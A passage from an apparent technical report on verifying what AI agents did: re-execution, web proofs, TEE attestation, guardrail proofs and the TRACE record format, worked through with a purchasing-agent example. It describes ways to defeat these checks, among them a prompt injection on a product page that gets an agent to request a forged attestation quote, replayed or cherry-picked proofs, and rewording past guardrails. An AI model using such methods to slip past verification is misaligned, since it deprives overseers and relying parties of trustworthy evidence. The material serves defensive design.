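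These tests make errors much more often than a rerun with the seed does. In one experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged 78% of cases in which a gateway had replaced the model. When the model stayed the same, the test still flagged 8% of cases with a slight change in temperature and 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort changed. A customer who sees an alarm should first ask the provider about its settings.

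*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also considers relays that send only some requests to another model, and estimates the share they divert. Because the estimate covers the service as a whole, even a perfect one would not show the supplier whether the advertised model was behind this order. An operator who recognises the test questions can also send those to the advertised model.

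### Committees and deposits

Several independent parties, rather than one auditor, can each run the computation and accept the majority's answer. Grigor and colleagues say this requires one full run per party and consider it practical only for small deterministic programs. In the optimistic version, the first answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, so it takes about as much computation as a single run when nobody objects. The operator can also pay a deposit that it loses if a challenge succeeds. By the earlier calculation, that deposit would have to be very large if challengers check only 1% of orders.

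*VeriLLM* (2025) adapts this method to language models. The operator commits to the model's intermediate values on a blockchain, and an unpredictable but checkable random function then selects the positions to rerun. Anyone who finds a mismatch larger than normal numerical differences can submit proof of it, and the parties can use a zero-knowledge proof if they still disagree. The design needs only one honest verifier, but someone has to pay that verifier to keep checking even though it almost never finds anything. Every verifier also sees the data it reruns, and a client may not want strangers to read its purchasing prompts.

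### Web proofs

An operator whose agent calls another company's model has no weights to commit to. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for this situation. Their adversary is the host that runs the agent's code, which in the purchasing case is the operator. The host may replace the model, alter inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and show only favourable results. They assume that the model company and other outside services behave correctly. They also assume that the verifier may try to learn private information, so the evidence must not expose the operator's API keys or private prompts.

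A saved copy of an encrypted web connection proves nothing by itself. Both ends share the same session keys, so the operator could have written the server's replies. A web proof prevents this by adding a notary.

1. The operator's harness and the notary set up the connection to the model company's server together. Each holds part of the client's secret keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
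2. The harness sends the prompt and reads the reply. The notary processes encrypted data and learns neither the text nor which server is at the other end.
3. When the connection closes, the notary signs a commitment to the whole transcript.
4. The operator shows the verifier selected parts of the transcript, leaving out the API key, for example. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

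The verifier also needs to know what the agent should have asked. In VET, an identity document lists the address of each service, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. The verifier checks that this code would produce the request and that the order matches the reply. The server handles the request like any other and needs no changes.

Grigor and colleagues compare web proofs with the alternatives as follows. The last column gives the total cost as a multiple of an ordinary call or run, and the 2026 figure comes from the systems described earlier.

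| Method | Where it fits | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | Outside APIs | Hardware maker, TEE and the API's server | About 1× |
| TEE running the computation | Models and tools on the operator's machine | Hardware maker and TEE | 1 to 1.3× |
| Committee re-execution | Small deterministic programs | An honest majority | One run per member |
| Optimistic re-execution | Deterministic programs | An honest majority and a challenger | About 1× if nobody objects |
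| Cryptographic proof | Small local models and tools in 2025, large models by late 2026 | The mathematics | 100 to 10,000× in 2025, about 40 to 95× by late 2026 |
| Web proof | Outside APIs | The notary and the API's server | 2 to 5× |

They measured web proofs with short messages, a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply, in conversations of up to 32 rounds.

| Model | Direct call | Through a TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
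|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.3×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

The abstract gives the overhead as typically below 3 times a direct call. Every first message meets that figure, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet does. The delay grows because each request repeats the conversation so far, and the notary's work depends on the length of the transcript, not the size of the model. Summarising older messages would reduce the delay. Opening the next connection while the model is still answering also reduces it, and cut set-up time for a six-message session from 9.8 seconds to about 1.5 seconds.

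A few extra seconds don't matter for the purchasing agent, but the size limits might. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 kilobytes of requests and 16 kilobytes of replies per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes of each. Three long offers could exceed the limit at either notary.

### TEE proxies and the trading agent

A TEE proxy runs inside a TEE, forwards the agent's request, receives the reply and signs both. In the measurements, its overhead was at most 18% over a direct call. Unlike the notary, it reads everything, including API keys. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it for public data such as prices, where a leak would do no harm. Because of the memory-bus attacks, the proxy also has to run in a data centre that the operator doesn't control.

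The researchers' trading agent, VeriTrade, uses both methods. It fetches market prices from CoinGecko and forecasts from the betting site Polymarket through a TEE proxy. It then queries Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision, using a web proof because that request contains an API key and perhaps a private prompt. The agent trades on a decentralised exchange and submits the evidence with each decision so anyone can check it. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the web proof and 4.2 seconds when the researchers used the TEE proxy for the model request as well. They accepted the extra 1.6 seconds to keep the prompt secret.

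This evidence shows that each submitted decision came from the listed services, but not that the agent made only one decision. A host could query the model 20 times and submit the answer it prefers with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues also say that VET does not guarantee freshness, so a host could present an old proof again. A supplier can prevent simple replays by requiring its nonce in the prompt, but the operator can still query the model repeatedly with the same nonce.

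Web proofs do not cover the harness's own code, such as the spending check. But a verifier that has the inputs can often do the check itself, without evidence about that code. Suppose the operator provides a web proof that the client's bank reported 8,000 euros of spending so far this month. The supplier can add the 40,000 for its own order and see that the total is below the 50,000 limit. If the operator places two such orders within a minute, however, both suppliers may receive a genuine proof of the same 8,000. The bank would have to reserve the money for each order to prevent that.

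### The root in each method

For a zero-knowledge proof, the root of trust is the mathematics and the weight commitment. The checker relies on software to apply the mathematics, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formal protocol and running code all match. The commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show that they belong to the model the operator advertises. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing the commitment from the published files. If they are private, the supplier needs an evaluator's signed test results for that commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and useful for comparing that version with the one outsiders evaluated.

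Re-execution's root of trust is an honest checker. The checker has to hold the right weights, choose its samples unpredictably and report what it finds. The supplier should also ask who pays the checker.

A web proof depends on trust in two parties, the notary and the model provider. An operator that runs the notary can sign transcripts of conversations that never took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest using a public notary, several notaries that must act together, or a notary inside a TEE, which made a 32-round session about 12% slower. None of these options reduces the need to trust the provider. The proof shows what the provider's server returned, but the model name in that reply is the provider's own claim. If the provider switches customers to a smaller model under the old name, the proof will still verify.

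## Tying the agent's actions to the root

Suppose the operator moves the purchasing agent to a confidential virtual machine at a cloud company it does not control, and the supplier accepts that machine's processor as the root of trust. The processor can sign hashes of the software it started, but those hashes don't refer to order 118, for 40,000 euros of goods. The operator has to link the order to the signed hashes, and if it does this carelessly, the supplier can't rely on them to show that the attested software placed the order, even if the root is sound.

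### What goes into the measurement

The launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel and harness because they are part of the machine's image. The weights, the prompt and the list of tools often arrive after launch, so the operator has to decide how the evidence will cover each of them.

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, consider the delay from hashing the weights unacceptable for files that can exceed 100 gigabytes. Their draft, from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, uses authenticated encryption instead, so decryption fails if anyone without the key has altered the file. They call this equivalent to hashing, but that is true only if the supplier trusts everyone who has held the key. An operator with the key could encrypt a cheaper model, which would decrypt without an error.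 For the purchasing agent, either the model's publisher should encrypt the weights and release the key only to the attested machine, or the loader should also hash the decrypted weights.

The prompt is small enough to hash at once. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping system prompts and filter rules in separate files outside the source code, so that each has its own hash. If the client then raises the spending limit, the supplier only has to accept one new reference value, without a new review of the harness.

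*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent inside a TEE can still silently acquire tools. Many harnesses fetch their tool list from a server while they run, so a payment tool added on Tuesday is missing from a measurement taken on Monday. The paper proposes putting the hash of a manifest of permitted tools in the agent's certificate. The measured harness must also refuse any tool that isn't in the manifest, because the hash alone doesn't block unlisted tools.

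The operator may want to keep some parts of the agent secret or change them daily, such as the agent's instructions for negotiating prices. The measured harness can confine these parts instead of hashing them. The instructions are text that only the model reads, so they can influence which order the agent proposes but cannot alter the spending check. However, a Python plug-in loaded into the harness's own process could overwrite the check in memory. Confinement is therefore reasonable for text, but the operator should measure code or run it in a separate process.

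How much the supplier learns from a matching hash depends on who can inspect the program behind it. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, a draft by Google employees, propose five levels:

1. The compiled program is public.
2. Outsiders can also run it.
3. The source code is public.
4. Outsiders can also rebuild the program from the source and get the same file.
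5. A formal proof of its security properties is available.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the spending check. At level 3, the supplier can read the source code but cannot tell whether the measured program came from it. Level 5 doesn't repeat level 4's rebuilding requirement, so a supplier offered a formal proof should still ask whether it applies to the running program. Operators assess their own level, and an outside evaluator then checks the assessment.

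### Keeping the agent away from the signer

A program inside the virtual machine gets a quote by sending the processor a short value to sign. The processor adds the measurements and signs, regardless of which program sent the value or why. So if the agent can run commands in the same virtual machine as the signer, a quote shows only that some program in that machine requested it.

Suppose the agent compares prices using a tool that runs Python scripts. A planted instruction on a rival's product page gets it to run a script that writes "order 118 passed the spending check", hashes the sentence and requests an attestation quote over the hash. The check never ran, but every measurement in the quote is correct because the approved software did start on a genuine processor.

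In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the deploying company's software hashes and signs each output without involving the language-model agent. On one machine, the operator can run the signer as a separate process and let only that process request quotes, though a kernel bug could remove this barrier. AMD's privilege levels, which Omega uses to separate its monitor from its agents, provide stronger isolation. A separate virtual machine for the signer is stronger still, but each virtual machine then needs its own attestation.

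Isolating the signing key adds very little delay. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on verifiable bills for language-model services, found that signing with an isolated key took 0.229 milliseconds longer per receipt than signing with an ordinary software key.

Separation achieves nothing if the signer accepts the agent's account of events. An agent that can send "check passed" to an isolated signer can get a false record signed just as easily. The signer has to build the record from what it observes, which means that it must handle the order itself:

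1. The agent proposes order 118 as structured data, with the supplier, the goods and the amount in separate fields.
2. The signer reads the amount, looks up the month's total and runs the spending check.
3. The signer writes the record, including the result of its own check, and obtains the signature.
4. The signer sends exactly those bytes to the supplier.

The agent must have no other route to the network or to the order-signing key. The record can still include the agent's explanation for choosing this supplier, in a field marked as the agent's own statement.

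### Binding one order to one quote

The value that the processor signs alongside the measurements can hold only 64 bytes on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, so the signer submits a hash. With n, x and y again standing for the nonce, the input and the order, it computes

d = H(n ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y))

Hashing x and y separately keeps the boundary between them fixed. If the signer joined the texts instead, the input "buy 4" with the output "0 chairs" would give the same value as the input "buy 40" with the output " chairs".

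The nonce rules out old quotes, and H(y) ties the quote to this order. Without H(x), the operator could present a genuine reply as the answer to another question, which is especially dangerous when the reply is as short as "approved". An order usually follows several model calls, so x can be the latest hash in a hash-chained log of those calls.

A nonce requires each supplier to send a challenge before each order. The RATS architecture also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are values that a trusted server publishes at intervals. An agent with fifty suppliers could put the current minute's identifier in every quote, and no supplier would need to send a challenge. But all fifty would accept the same identifier, so the signed order must name its supplier and include a number that the supplier accepts only once.

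Sokolov links the agent's actions to the root by including in the agent's own record the identifier and hash of a recent verdict on the machine. A later reviewer can then look up the machine's state at the time of the action. The signer should add this reference, because an agent that writes its own records could cite a good verdict on some other machine.

### One quote per action, per batch or per session

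In Jin and colleagues' experiments on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a quote took 97.8 milliseconds. At that rate, quoting 10,000 actions separately would take a little over 16 minutes. The signer can reduce this time by covering many actions with one quote, or by attesting a signing key once and using it to sign the actions.

| | A quote for every action | A quote for every 100 actions | A session key attested once |
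|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting time for 10,000 actions | 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds, plus 10,000 ordinary signatures |
| When the supplier has the evidence | With the order | When the batch closes | With the order |
| Finished actions that a crash can leave without evidence | 1 | Up to 100 | 1 |
| Age of the measurements | Current | Current when the batch closes | As old as the session |
| What a thief can do with a copied session key | No such key exists | No such key exists | Sign from anywhere until suppliers stop accepting the key |

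For a batch, the signer computes d for each action, combines the values in a Merkle tree and puts the root hash in the quote. In a batch of 100, each supplier receives the quote, its own entry and seven other hashes, so it can check that its entry is in the batch without seeing other suppliers' orders. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this arrangement when several parties share a model run, with one hardware quote for all of them.

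Batching delays the evidence. An agent that acts once a second fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes, but one that places four orders a day needs 25 days. The signer should therefore close a batch after a fixed time, such as five seconds, even if it is not full. If the machine crashes before the quote, the waiting entries can no longer be attested. Saving them to disk is not enough, because the host could have altered the disk and the restarted software cannot confirm that unsigned entries are genuine. The host can also cause a crash deliberately. A crash only delays a supplier that waits for the quote before shipping, but it leaves a gap in the client's monthly record.

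With a session key, the signer generates a key pair at the start, puts a hash of the public key in one quote and signs each later action with the private key. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway on Nitro Enclaves that works this way. In 95% of cases, checking the attestation took at most 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session at most 4.0, and both happen once per session. The live test covered only 30 requests to a commercial model, but each took about 3.3 seconds, so this set-up would be hard to notice.

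*PAL\*M* compared the two approaches on Intel TDX with three small models. Producing evidence for a single prompt added 43% to 64% to the running time, while producing it for a whole session added 4% to 11%. The single-prompt percentages are high partly because answering one prompt takes so little time.

The main risk of a session key is theft. An attacker who exploits a bug in the harness and copies the key from memory can sign false orders on another computer, and the old quote will support all of them. Shorter sessions limit the damage. Replacing the key every hour takes 24 quotes a day, or about 2.3 seconds of quoting in total. Requiring a quote for every action prevents signing from another computer. However, an attacker who has taken over the running harness can still request quotes that contain the original launch measurements.

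The purchasing agent should get an attestation quote for every order, because a tenth of a second's delay is negligible for an order of 40,000 euros. It can sign its catalogue searches and model calls with a session key.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built and tested a complete system of this kind. In their scenario, a developer offers an agent to the public and claims to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Users want evidence that the guardrail ran, but the developer wants to keep the agent private.

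The developer puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch, before the wrapper loads the private agent, so the measurement does not cover the agent. Everything the agent receives or produces passes through the wrapper. For each input x and response r, the wrapper requests a quote that contains the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). The user computes the expected measurement from the open-source wrapper, recomputes the hash and checks Amazon's signature. In the purchasing case, the operator's negotiating instructions would replace the private agent, and the spending check would replace the guardrail.

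The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages on services such as Telegram, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach the model only through a local proxy that applies the guardrail. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking program that searches the web.

The evaluation covered three simulated attacks. In 10 trials the developer altered a line of the guardrail's code, in 100 someone changed a random byte of the attestation document, and in 100 the developer changed the response. Verification rejected the altered material in all 210 trials, as hashes and signatures should guarantee. The results show that the parts were connected correctly. No trial included an agent attacking the wrapper from inside the enclave, which would have been a harder test.

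| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the quote | 97.8 ms | Not needed | |
| Checking the quote | 5.1 ms | Not needed | |

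The added time ranges from about 25% to 38%. The paper attributes it to encryption and network proxies, since the language model ran on outside servers. These percentages are rough because response times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds for the 2,828-millisecond figure.

The server for the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its whole operating system and all its software in memory. An operator that already rents a machine of that size would pay much less extra.

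Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails work. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of the items it labelled unsafe really were (its precision). The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

The guardrail missed 46% of the unsafe content, and a user would have received a valid proof with each item it missed. Loki did better at finding false statements, with an F1 of 0.76.

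These errors are one reason the researchers refuse to call their system proof of safety. Another is that a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and try different wordings until one gets through. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so they suggest restricting the agent to text that the enclave cannot execute. The spending check is harder to fool with wording than Llama Guard 3 because it only compares numbers, such as a payment of 60,000 against a limit of 50,000.

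The proof also has a gap that depends on where the guardrail's model runs. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran on another company's servers. The measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model's weights, so users had to trust that company for every "safe" label.

In one version of the system, the agent decides when to request a quote and passes its intended response to an attestation server inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues argue that the response still goes through the guardrail, because the model has to write it as part of a tool call. But this version leaves out x, so a user could not tell which question a signed "yes" answered. The server also attests any text it receives, so an agent that can run shell commands might send it downloaded text that the guardrail never screened. The main design avoids both problems because the wrapper requests the quote.

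### Actions that leave the boundary

When the signer sends order 118 to the supplier, it can record the bytes it sent and the reply it received, but not what the supplier's computer did with the order. The same applies to outside tools. If a currency service returns a wrong exchange rate, the evidence can show which rate the agent received and from which server, and an investigator can then question the company that runs the service.

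A tool that runs in its own TEE can provide a quote before the agent uses it. To defend against relaying, the quote must contain a hash of the tool's public key for this connection. Spina and colleagues warn that this check fails in many ordinary deployments. Large services often put a load balancer or content delivery network in front of their servers that decrypts traffic before passing it on. The agent then sees the intermediary's key, which doesn't match the hash in the quote. To avoid this, the service can switch to a load balancer that forwards connections without decrypting them, or the agent and the tool can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. The service should also refuse "0-RTT" data, a shortcut for resuming connections, because it lets an attacker resend a captured message and the supplier might then receive the same order twice.

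*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, reports that two of the four model companies it examined, Anthropic and Google, sign the tool calls that their models produce. The signatures let each company confirm that a customer has returned earlier reasoning and tool calls unaltered. They do not let a third party, such as the supplier, verify where a call came from.

Evidence becomes harder to combine when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks another company's freight agent to arrange delivery, and the freight agent books a carrier. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a design that provides separate signed evidence of which company released this exact output and whether the delegating company had authorised this particular hand-over. An investigator would need both, because a company can release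 a genuine booking that nobody asked it to make.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule for how much authority survives a hand-over. If K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the sets of actions permitted at each step, the last agent may perform only those in

K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃

If the client allows freight bookings up to 2,000 euros, the purchasing agent names carriers A and B, and the freight company permits its agent to use only B and C, the freight agent may book carrier B for up to 2,000 euros. Signatures link the steps, so nobody can remove a restriction undetected.

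The agents can link their action records in a similar way. Each signs a record that includes a hash of the one it received:

eᵢ = Sign(kᵢ, H(eᵢ₋₁) ‖ H(xᵢ) ‖ H(yᵢ))

where kᵢ is the agent's attested signing key. An investigator who has all the records can follow a freight booking back to order 118. According to Otsuka and colleagues, both organisations in a hand-over have to keep records that agree with each other. The purchasing agent should therefore obtain a signed acknowledgement, in case the freight company later denies having received the request.

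Forwarding all the original quotes to the client is safer than letting each agent check only its neighbour, because the client's verifier can then apply one policy to every machine. With neighbour-only checks, the purchasing agent's machine verifies the freight agent, the freight agent verifies the carrier's agent, and the client infers that the carrier's agent is sound. Forough and colleagues describe this inference as an open problem and say that no current TEE architecture natively supports it. Whether the inference holds depends on what each party claimed and whether the freight agent had authority to vouch for others. The freight agent may also have accepted firmware that the client would reject. Even when all the quotes are forwarded, a company whose only root of trust is a key in a file can still falsify its own part.

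The recipient also needs a rule for missing evidence. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the recipient mark missing, replayed or contradictory events as gaps, and that other parties be able to attach records disputing an entry. Under this proposal, the recipient refuses an action or treats it as uncertain if the authority for it is missing or out of date. The paper acknowledges that its format does not establish that a producer's assertions are true.

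### The TRACE record

Two companies can exchange such evidence more easily if they use the same format. *TRACE* (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification for such a format. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, had contributed the specification to the foundation. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute also helped develop it.

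| Part of the record | Contents | What the supplier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and issue time | An identifier for the agent and the time of the record | Evidence that the client authorised the order |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | A trusted source for the expected hash |
| Runtime | The type of TEE, its measurement and an address for checking it | Someone who has read the measured software |
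| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforced them | The rules themselves |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | The label's definition |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and the number of calls | The transcript |
| Build provenance | Which build system produced the software | Confidence in that build system |
| Appraisal | A verdict, the verifier's name and the policy it applied | A reason to trust that verifier |
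| Transparency | The address of an entry in a public log | A check that the entry matches |
| Key | A public key tied to the record | A signature on order 118 from the matching private key |

Version 0.1 accepts Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 as roots, along with an "opaque" option that users must select explicitly. It does not accept Nitro Enclaves or a TPM by itself, so Jin and colleagues' system could not produce a record on its current hardware.

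The published sample record shows why a verifier has to check the fields as well as the signature. It describes a payments agent on an AMD machine and gives a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic does not distribute. An agent that calls the model over the internet can only copy that hash from someone else's claim. The sample's issue time is in June 2025, but the address of its log entry contains a date in June 2026. It also has no nonce, so a supplier that wants a fresh record for each order would need to add one. These may just be careless choices in an illustration, but a verifier that checked only signatures would accept similar errors in a real record.

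*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that a TRACE record does not prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, does not protect the TEE against side channels, and contains none of the model's chain of thought. The hash of the tool transcript also covers only the calls that the measured software observed. The specification therefore offers less than OPAQUE's chief executive described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), saying that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did."

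The format is still a developer preview and may change before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies use it. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the foundation and OPAQUE later removed the coalition from their statements.

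### MITRE's framework for continuous checks

A TRACE record describes one run of an agent. Spina and colleagues address the hours or weeks after a machine passes its start-up check, when an attacker might take it over. Their May 2026 draft has three layers of evidence. The platform layer covers the processor, its firmware and any GPU. The image layer covers the software and the AI files, including weights, prompts and filter rules. The runtime layer covers the kernel's memory, newly started programs and network connections every 60 seconds by default.

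A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with reference values and gives a verdict of pass, alert or fail. If any layer fails, the whole verdict is a fail, which should also cut off the machine's access to its keys. Each published verdict is signed and contains the machine's identifier, its status, a timestamp and a counter that only increases. If the machine sends nothing for two intervals, normally 120 seconds, the system publishes a failure. After a restart, the machine must pass every check again.

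The purchasing agent's signer could require a current pass before signing an order. An attacker who attacks just after a check would still have nearly a minute to place an order. The draft recommends support for checks on demand, so the supplier could request one before accepting a 40,000-euro risk.

The appraiser runs inside or next to the protected machine, and outsiders see only its signed verdict. This keeps private data in the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network, but the supplier has to depend on rules it may never have seen. The draft lets the platform's vendor set the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software, while the company that operates the application sets the rules for runtime behaviour. In the purchasing case, the supplier distrusts that company. The draft recommends including a hash of the appraiser's configuration in the evidence.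 The supplier should also ask for the configuration itself and check that it matches the hash.

The framework allows more than one root, but requires each piece of evidence to disclose whether its signatures lead straight to the chip maker, pass through a cloud company's verification service, or pass through an online service that the chip maker runs. For outside users who did not choose the cloud company, it suggests accepting only evidence that leads straight to the chip maker. That default suits the supplier poorly because the draft relies on the cloud company's guards and locks to prevent physical attacks, so the supplier also needs that company's endorsement that the server is in its data centre.

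Spina and colleagues also exclude denial of service, unknown side channels and faults in the application. They leave attestation between agents to future work, so the framework does not yet cover the hand-over to the freight agent. It also does not detect attacks that change only data. If an attacker changes the monthly limit in the harness's memory from 50,000 to 500,000 euros, no new program starts and no unusual connection appears, so the machine still passes attestation.

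## Making the choice and combining roots

A designer who has filled in the form for the claim, the adversary, the relying party and how long the evidence must last can rule out most roots of trust before considering price. The table shows which roots can support each of the seven claims. Each cell lists the adversaries the evidence withstands and, after the semicolon, any further condition. "Operator" means an operator with administrator rights but no physical access, and "host" means the cloud host's software and administrators. "All" means every adversary on the operator's side, including the maker of the server's equipment and anyone who opens the server. A dash means the root cannot support the claim.

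| Claim | Software key | TPM | TEE | Proof or rerun | Web proof | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for every claim | The operator is honest | The chip is in this machine, and nobody opens it | Someone guards the server, and nobody has extracted an attestation key | The mathematics is sound, or the checker is honest | The notary and the web server are honest | The witness is honest and independent of the operator |
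| 1. This key signed the record | Outsider; nobody has copied the key | Outsider, agent; only the signer can call the chip | Outsider, operator, host, agent; the key stays in the approved signer | – | – | – |
| 2. This machine started this software | – | Outsider, operator, agent | Outsider, operator, host, agent; debug mode is off | – | – | – |
| 3. This model, prompt and tool set were loaded | – | Outsider, operator, agent; a measured loader hashes the files | Outsider, operator, host, agent; the same, and the virtual machine checks the GPU | All, but not for tools; the commitment matches the advertised model | All, but only for the prompt and the model's name | – |
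| 4. This output came from that configuration on this input | – | Outsider; nobody alters the software in memory | Outsider, operator, host, agent; the signer sees the input and output itself | All, for the model's computation; the operator does not choose the seed | All | All; the model company kept copies |
| 5. A named check ran on every action | – | Outsider; the same, and actions have no other route | Outsider, operator, host, agent; actions have no other route | – | – | All; the witness runs the check, and actions have no other route |
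| 6. The actions stayed within a written rule | – | Outsider; the same, and nobody restores an old total | Outsider, operator, host, agent; the same, with one total for all copies | – | – | All; the witness sees every action that counts |
| 7. The agent is disposed to behave well | – | – | – | – | – | – |

If the TEE is in the operator's office, the operator can open the server, so the designer has to delete "operator" from that whole column. A monitor like the one Li and colleagues built counts as an outside witness for claim 6 only if the operator does not administer it.

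The nearest substitute for claim 7 is a signed test result. Jin and colleagues cite several projects that use TEEs to produce unforgeable scores for a model's performance, fairness or safety, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

### Eliminating roots in order

1. Strike out every root that the adversary controls. Find out who can read the key, who administers the machine and who can open its case.
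2. Strike out every root that cannot support the claim.
3. Strike out every root that the deployment cannot supply, for example because nobody outside the model company has the weights.
4. Compare the remaining roots by cost, disclosure and recovery. Disclosure means who gets to see the prompts, prices and code. Recovery means how quickly someone can replace the root after it fails, and which old records remain usable.

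For the supplier of the 40,000-euro order, step 1 removes the software key, the TPM and any TEE in the operator's office. Step 2 removes proofs, reruns and web proofs, because none of them shows that the harness ran the spending check. No outside party witnessed what happened in the harness either, so the supplier has no candidates left.

If the list is empty, the deployment or the claim has to change. If the operator moves the harness to a cloud company it does not control, a TEE becomes a candidate again. Alternatively, the supplier could settle for the claim that the order is within the client's limit, and check it itself from a web proof of the bank's monthly total. Deleting the operator from the adversary field would also produce a candidate, but the operator could still forge the evidence.

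Eliminating options works better than scoring them and adding up the points. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of agents on blockchains, gives zero-knowledge proofs 5 points for verifiability, optimistic re-execution 3 and TEEs 2. A high score doesn't help an operator whose model company keeps the weights secret. The study also counts the manufacturer as the only party a TEE's user has to trust, omitting whoever guards the server and whoever inspected the program. It puts the limit for proofs at about 1 billion parameters, but FlashProve has since handled a model with 400 billion.

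The study's warning about availability is more useful. Companies are adopting TEEs because they can deploy them today, although the study rates them the weakest of the three. A designer who starts with step 3 is likely to choose TEEs too, without noticing that the adversary owns the server.

### Different roots for different components

An agent often needs more than one root, because a model behind an API, a price feed and a spending check run in different places. Grigor and colleagues prove a theorem about such combinations. They describe an agent A as a core, which is the language model, together with a set of tools. Each component c has its own method of proof, which withstands a set of adversaries Adv(c). The combined evidence for an agent with tools t₁ to tₙ then withstands

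Adv(A) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(t₁) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tₙ)

The combined evidence withstands only those adversaries that every component's proof withstands. Suppose a web proof covers the purchasing agent's model calls, and a TEE in the operator's office covers the spending check. The operator can defeat the TEE but not the web proof, and so can forge a complete set of evidence by forging the check. A more reliable notary would not prevent this, so the designer should spend the money on moving the TEE out of the operator's office.

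Grigor and colleagues argue by contradiction. The verifier accepts an output only if every component's proof is valid and the pieces fit into one consistent transcript. If it accepts a false output, at least one component's proof must have been forged, which that component's method was supposed to prevent. The chance of a successful forgery is at most the sum of the chances for the individual proofs, which remains negligible for a transcript of limited length.

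Without the consistency check, the operator could combine genuine prices from Monday with a genuine model reply from Tuesday, and each individual proof would still verify.

The agent's identity document lists the method of proof for each component, and the agent's identifier is a hash of that document. If the operator replaces a web proof with a weaker method, the identifier changes. A supplier that stored the old identifier can detect the change by comparing it with the new one.

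Sometimes neither root supports a useful claim alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a zero-knowledge proof about a program's code does not show that the program is running now, while a TEE's report on secret code shows that something is running but not what it does. If both refer to the same code hash, the supplier learns that the running program has the proven property. That assurance fails if either the proof or the report is false.

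### Requiring two roots for the same claim

The supplier can also demand two kinds of evidence for one claim, so that a forger has to defeat both. The combination then withstands any adversary that either kind would withstand alone.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one root has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and another has a 2% chance, and that the failures are independent. If the roots cover different components, either failure is enough to break the whole:

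1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069, or 6.9%

If both roots have to support the same claim, they must both fail:

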